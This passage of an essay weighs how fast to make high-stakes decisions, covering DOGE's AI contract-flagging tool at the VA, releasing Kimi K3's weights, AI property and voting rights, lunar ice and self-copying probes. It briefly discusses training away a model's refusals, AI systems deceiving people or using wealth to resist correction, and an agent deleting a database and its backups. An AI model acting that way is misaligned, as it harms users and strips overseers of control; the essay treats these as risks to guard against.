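The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and pays benefits for military veterans. In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government, wrote an AI tool to find contracts the VA could do without. He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, and finished the first version on his second day. As ProPublica reported that June, the tool read roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract and labelled more than 2,000 contracts "MUNCHABLE".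 It also valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000.

Lavingia told ProPublica that the VA cancelled nothing without human review and that he would never recommend simply following his code's output. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in developing cancer treatments. This doesn't establish that the VA cancelled them because the code had flagged them. The department's spokesman said that its experts and senior staff had carefully reviewed each decision and that no veteran would lose care or benefits. But at a Washington forum held by lawmakers and covered by ProPublica, Benjamin Ambrose said nobody was left to do his former job, which was to fix errors between VA computer systems that kept veterans from receiving benefits.

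The two decisions to sort here are what to tell the model to look for, which affects every contract it reads, and whether to cancel a particular contract.

The instructions rate 2 for irreversibility, because the VA could discard the list. Scale rates 8, since the department had about 76,000 contracts. Novelty rates 6. The VA's spokesman said that, as far as the department knew, nobody had done such a review before. He meant this as praise, but it is also a good reason to check the method. Lavingia told the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but hospitals also rely on many services that support it indirectly. ProPublica's analysis of the prompts describes an internet service contract that the model marked for cancellation, even though the VA needs internet access.

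The instructions therefore belong on the slow track, but only for a day or two. People who manage VA contracts could test the tool on a few hundred whose importance they already know. Anyone who sorted the results by value would also have noticed a thousand identical figures. The wait ends when the tool makes few serious mistakes on that test. A presidential order gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts, so two days would have used a fifteenth of that time.

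The cancellations are harder to sort because they differ so much. The best evidence on how often they go wrong is the VA's list of about 875 contracts to cancel, drawn up a few weeks before Lavingia wrote his tool. According to ABC News' *VA begins reversing contract cancellations that support medical care, facilities* (2025), the department began reversing some of the cancellations within two days. The reversals included contracts for inspections that the law requires before staff may use X-ray machines and CT scanners. Military Times' *After review, VA scales back plans for contract cancellations* (2025) reports that the department cut the list to 585 after another week of review.

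A third of the contracts came off the list that week. Some may have survived because of public criticism rather than because cancelling them was a mistake, and the list predates the tool. But a third is a reasonable first guess at the chance that a hurried cancellation is wrong.

The VA also provided a figure for the cost of delay. In the Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts* (2025), it expected the cancellations to free about $900 million, or $1.5 million per contract. If it would otherwise have spent that over two years, each useless contract wastes about $15,000 a week. A week's delay wastes nothing when the contract turns out to be needed, so the average waste is two thirds of that, or $10,000. Staff time might add $2,000. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of the mistakes, the week is worthwhile when

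⅓ × L × 0.6 > $12,000,

which means when a wrong cancellation does more than $60,000 of damage that the VA can't undo.

One rater might estimate that damage at $20,000, because the VA reversed some cancellations almost immediately and many of the contracts paid for presentation slides and meeting minutes. A week of review would then save $4,000 and cost $12,000, so she would choose the fast track.

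Another rater might argue that reversal soon gets harder and put the damage at $200,000, which makes the week worth $40,000. Federal rules let the VA reinstate a terminated contract only if the contractor agrees in writing, and by then the contractor may have moved its staff to other work. A congressional staffer quoted in Federal News Network's *VA cuts support work for new EHR after canceling hundreds of contracts* (2025) said the VA had reinstated some contracts but not others. The department also has fewer people to arrange replacements. GAO's *Veterans Affairs* (2026) shows that the number of contracting officials fell by 15 per cent between April and November 2025, though GAO doesn't connect this with the cancellations.

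The two raters agree about the chance of a mistake, the reviewers' skill and the harm from waiting. They disagree only about how hard a cancellation is to reverse, and each is probably right about some of the contracts. Canceling a contract for slides rates about 2 for irreversibility, and canceling one for equipment rates about 6. The VA could cancel a slides contract at once and spend a week reviewing any contract that involves equipment, safety, research samples or a legal duty.

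During that week, the people who use a service would explain what would stop without it and who else could do the work. An internal VA email from early 2025, before the tool existed, limited them to one sentence of at most 255 characters. The wait should end when a named official accepts or rejects their explanation in writing. The VA says the responsible staff could already stop a cancellation they thought harmful, but Military Times' sources said there was little or no consultation with key staff.

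Outsiders can't easily tell who is right. ProPublica reported that Democrats on the Senate's veterans committee counted 655 cancelled contracts, dozens more than the VA had disclosed, and that two senators asked the VA's inspector general to investigate.

Claimed savings need checking too, because they make delay look expensive. DOGE claimed $1.76 billion in savings from ending a military health contract, but GAO found that nobody had ended it, according to Defense News' *DOGE said it saved $1.7 billion by terminating a military health IT* (2026). That contract wasn't one of the VA's 585, but if the VA's savings figure were double the true amount, the week of review would be worthwhile at $35,000 of damage instead of $60,000.

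### Publishing a model's weights

In mid-July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced a model called Kimi K3, and later that month published the weights for anyone to download. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that the model scored close to the leading Western models on popular benchmarks, but far behind them in an independent British test of cyber abilities.

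A rater should sort the publication together with everything that strangers later do with their copies, including changing them. Anews' *Meta unveils new open AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) reports that Meta said it had built "strong safeguards" into its own open model, released in October. But people who have the weights can keep training the model. AI Central's newsletter article *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* explains that they can adapt one to a special task in hours on a single powerful processor. A hospital can teach the model its own terminology this way, but somebody else can train away its refusals. A rater should therefore judge how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards.

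Irreversibility rates 10, and scale rates 8 because one capable attacker could harm a great many people. Novelty rates 4. Developers have published many models before, so there are past cases to learn from, but each new model can do things earlier ones couldn't.

AI Central points out that open weights let an organisation run a model on its own machines without sending private data to another company, and that nobody can withdraw the model. When Anthropic retired two older models, every application built on them had to switch or stop working. But delaying a release by a month only postpones these benefits. If 100,000 organisations would each gain $500 a month from the weights, the delay costs them $50 million in total, and testing the model might cost another $5 million.

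Suppose the worst plausible misuse would do $100 billion of damage, and a month of outside testing has an even chance of revealing the danger if it exists. The month is worthwhile when

q × $100 billion × 0.5 > $55 million,

or when the chance of such misuse is above about one in 900.

A rater who puts the chance at one in 200 would expect the month to save $250 million and would hold the weights back, while one who puts it at one in 5,000 would expect it to save only $10 million and would publish. There are good arguments for the lower estimate. Chinese developers such as Alibaba and Z.ai had already published strong models, so Moonshot's release adds only the harm that attackers couldn't do with those. If Kimi K3 is also weak at cyberattacks, the added harm may be small.

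The raters would agree on the track if they agreed on how much more this model helps an attacker than the models already public. Testers can measure this beforehand, so the release belongs on the slow track until they have. The developer would first offer the model only on its own computers. Meanwhile, outside testers would get a copy they could retrain, and would compare it with earlier open models on tasks useful for cyberattacks and biological weapons. After a month, the developer would release the weights unless the testers found that the model gave substantially more help. In that case, the developer would keep the weights and continue selling access. If a test like the British one had covered all the serious dangers before the release and had the same result, Moonshot would have had little reason to wait longer.

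A test result also becomes less reliable with time, because people find better ways to use a model after its release. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that techniques applied after the main training, such as better prompting and tools, improve models each year by as much as roughly tripling their training computation would. If a model with published weights improved at that rate, after two years it would perform like one trained with nine times the computation. Testers should therefore give the model the best tools they have and leave a margin for better ones. The margin needn't cover decades, because newer open models will eventually overtake this one and an attacker would then have no reason to use it.

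### Property and votes for AI systems

Suppose a parliament is debating a bill that would ban cruelty to AI systems and allow them to own property and vote. These are separate decisions. If they turn out to be mistakes, a later parliament can repeal the ban with little harm, but the new voters will have a say in whether they keep the vote.

Giving AIs the vote rates 9 for irreversibility and 10 for both scale and novelty. The scale is hard to limit because software is easy to copy. In a country of 50 million voters, a company could run 51 million copies of one model and, if each had a vote, could decide elections by how it trained the model. Parliament could give all the copies one vote between them, but then it would have to decide when two copies have become different enough to count as two voters.

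Property rates 7 for irreversibility. An AI system that never dies and invests $1,000 at 5 per cent above inflation would have about $17 million after 200 years, which it could spend on lawyers and political campaigns to protect its position. This part of the bill has some precedent, because companies can also outlive people and already own property, but people own companies and can close them.

There is a serious case for granting AI systems rights early. If some of them can suffer, every year without protection may harm a great many. Reform would also become less likely each year, because the industries that use their work would have more to lose from it. Early rights could also make people safer. An AI system that has goals and no legal way to pursue them has a reason to deceive people or take what it wants. If it could earn money, keep it and enforce contracts in court, it would have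 something to lose by breaking the law, and both sides could gain from trade. People might also get better terms by offering these rights while they are still the stronger side.

The argument from suffering mainly supports the ban on cruelty, because someone who owns property can still be mistreated, as rich prisoners sometimes are. A vote might help eventually, but a ban would help sooner and be easier to correct. Parliament can therefore fast-track the ban, starting with measures that would waste little if AI systems turn out to feel nothing.

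The safety argument supports giving AI systems property rights, but a right gives a system a reason to cooperate only if the system expects to keep it. The system has less reason to rely on a right that parliament can cancel next year, but if parliament can't cancel it, people lose an important protection in case the system's goals turn out to be harmful. A reversible trial, which works well for many other decisions, would therefore remove part of the benefit here.

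*Claude's Constitution* sets out the values that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, wants its models to have. The company states that it is uncertain whether Claude has any moral status. It also asks Claude to prioritize human oversight over its other ethical values, because imperfect training may produce a model with harmful values or mistaken beliefs. Anthropic writes that humanity doesn't have to get everything right but does have to "avoid irrecoverable mistakes".

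The same reasoning counts against giving AI systems power that people can't take back, since a system with harmful values could use its wealth or votes to prevent people from correcting it. This reasoning doesn't apply forever. Anthropic prioritizes oversight only for the current period of AI development and expects parts of the document to look wrong later. The company also makes money by selling Claude's work, so its view of what AI systems are owed isn't impartial.

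Property and votes raise unsettled moral questions, so they go to the slow track whatever the other estimates are. The harm from delay is unknown and could be very large, though the ban on cruelty would reduce it.

Slow handling could include a limited experiment with property. A human trustee could hold the money an AI system earns and spend it as the system asks, and a court could freeze the account. This would give the system a weaker reason to cooperate than full ownership would, but it would provide some evidence of whether such systems keep their bargains. Meanwhile, Parliament could fund research into whether AI systems can suffer and how to check their goals.

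The wait for full property rights could end when independent researchers can reliably detect harmful goals and two successive parliaments, with an election between them, approve the change. Voting rights would also require an accepted rule for counting copies. Parliament should have to debate the evidence in public every five years and vote on whether to keep waiting, so that the companies that profit from the delay can't extend it indefinitely.

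Someone who expects AI systems to become powerful enough to resist people within a few years might grant them property much sooner. She may think that secure property would cut the chance of a violent conflict from 10 to 6 per cent, while a sceptic may think the extra resources would raise it from 10 to 12 per cent. No experiment with today's systems could show which of them is right, but the trustee scheme would test whether AI systems respond to such incentives.

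### Ice on the Moon and probes that copy themselves

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries from claiming the Moon or any other celestial body as territory. It is less clear about who owns material mined there, and a 2015 US law lets American companies keep what they extract. Suppose AI and robots make mining in space practical, and a company announces that it will take most of the accessible ice near the Moon's south pole. A few years later, a country prepares to launch a probe that can land on an asteroid, build copies of itself from the rock and send them to other stars.

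Taking a few tonnes of ice for research wouldn't justify much deliberation. The company's larger claim does, because others will follow its example if it succeeds. The decision to sort is therefore whether whoever arrives first may keep nearly everything. It rates 6 for irreversibility, because governments could later redistribute the rights but would have to overcome an owner that had grown rich from them. It rates 8 for scale. It rates 5 for novelty, because people have divided up land, fishing grounds and the seabed before, often badly.

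For the probe, the unit is the first machine and all its descendants. If every probe copies itself once a year and materials don't run short, there will be 32 probes after five years, about a million after 20 and about a billion after 30. An engineer who discovers a design mistake after five years might still be able to stop all 32. Copying can also introduce mistakes, and with a million copies, even a one-in-a-million fault is likely to appear somewhere. The probe rates 10 for both irreversibility and scale, and 9 for novelty.

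Delaying the probe would lose almost nothing, given how long it would take to reach other galaxies. A state might still fear that a rival will launch first, which gives it reason to seek a common ban, since the rival has the same fear. The launch belongs on the slow track, and no deadline should end the wait automatically. The state could first send ordinary probes that can't copy themselves. It would then have to show that a command to stop still works after many generations of copying. Engineers could test this in simulations and with machines on Earth that depend on parts only people can supply. Even then, the state should launch the self-copying probe only with broad agreement among other countries about who may settle what.

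Delay matters more for the ice. Suppose claiming it now would do the company's home country 50 units of harm on average, through retaliation and years of conflict over the rule it had set, while losing the ice to a rival would do 100. If p is the chance that a rival takes the ice during two years of negotiation, the expected harm from waiting is 100p, so the country should wait when p is below one half. An official who puts p at 20 per cent would choose the slow track, while one who puts it at 70 per cent would choose the fast one.

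Both officials count only their own country's losses. If the rival would use the ice in much the same way, the world loses little when one country gets it instead of the other, but a bad rule would still harm it. An international body would therefore favour waiting even if it agreed that p was 70 per cent. The official who expects a race could also recommend that, instead of claiming everything, her country let the company start mining on a small scale and publicly promise to accept the terms of a later agreement. This would secure a place in the negotiations without settling the rule.

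During the wait, governments would negotiate how to share the ice, who may exclude others from a site and how to settle disputes. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend starting work on the legal framework for such claims now, before anyone can make them, which would also shorten the wait. The wait should end when an agreement takes effect, or after five years at the latest. Without a deadline, a country with no prospect of mining the ice could block everyone else without losing anything. If the deadline passes without an agreement, each company might be allowed to take up to a twentieth of the known ice, which would let work begin while leaving most of the ice to be governed by later rules.

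### The five decisions compared

All the ratings and costs in the table are the author's estimates.

| Decision | Irreversibility | Scale | Novelty | Cost of waiting | Track | What ends the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes a live database and its backups | 8 | 5 | 1 | $10 | Slow, for minutes | A person approves or refuses |
| VA tells a model which contracts to flag | 2 | 8 | 6 | Two days | Slow, for days | Few serious mistakes on known contracts |
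| VA cancels a flagged contract | 2 for slides, 6 for equipment | 1 to 6 | 2 | About $12,000 a week | Fast for slides, slow for equipment | An official accepts or rejects the users' answer |
| Developer publishes a model's weights | 10 | 8 | 4 | $55 million a month | Slow, for a month | Tests find little added danger |
| State gives AI systems property or votes | 7 for property, 9 for votes | 10 | 10 | Unknown | Slow, for years | Reliable checks on goals, and two parliaments agree |
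| Company claims most of the Moon's polar ice | 6 | 8 | 5 | Depends on rivals | Slow, for up to five years | An agreement or the deadline |
| State launches self-copying probes | 10 | 10 | 9 | Almost nothing | Slow, with no deadline | A proven way to stop them, and broad agreement |
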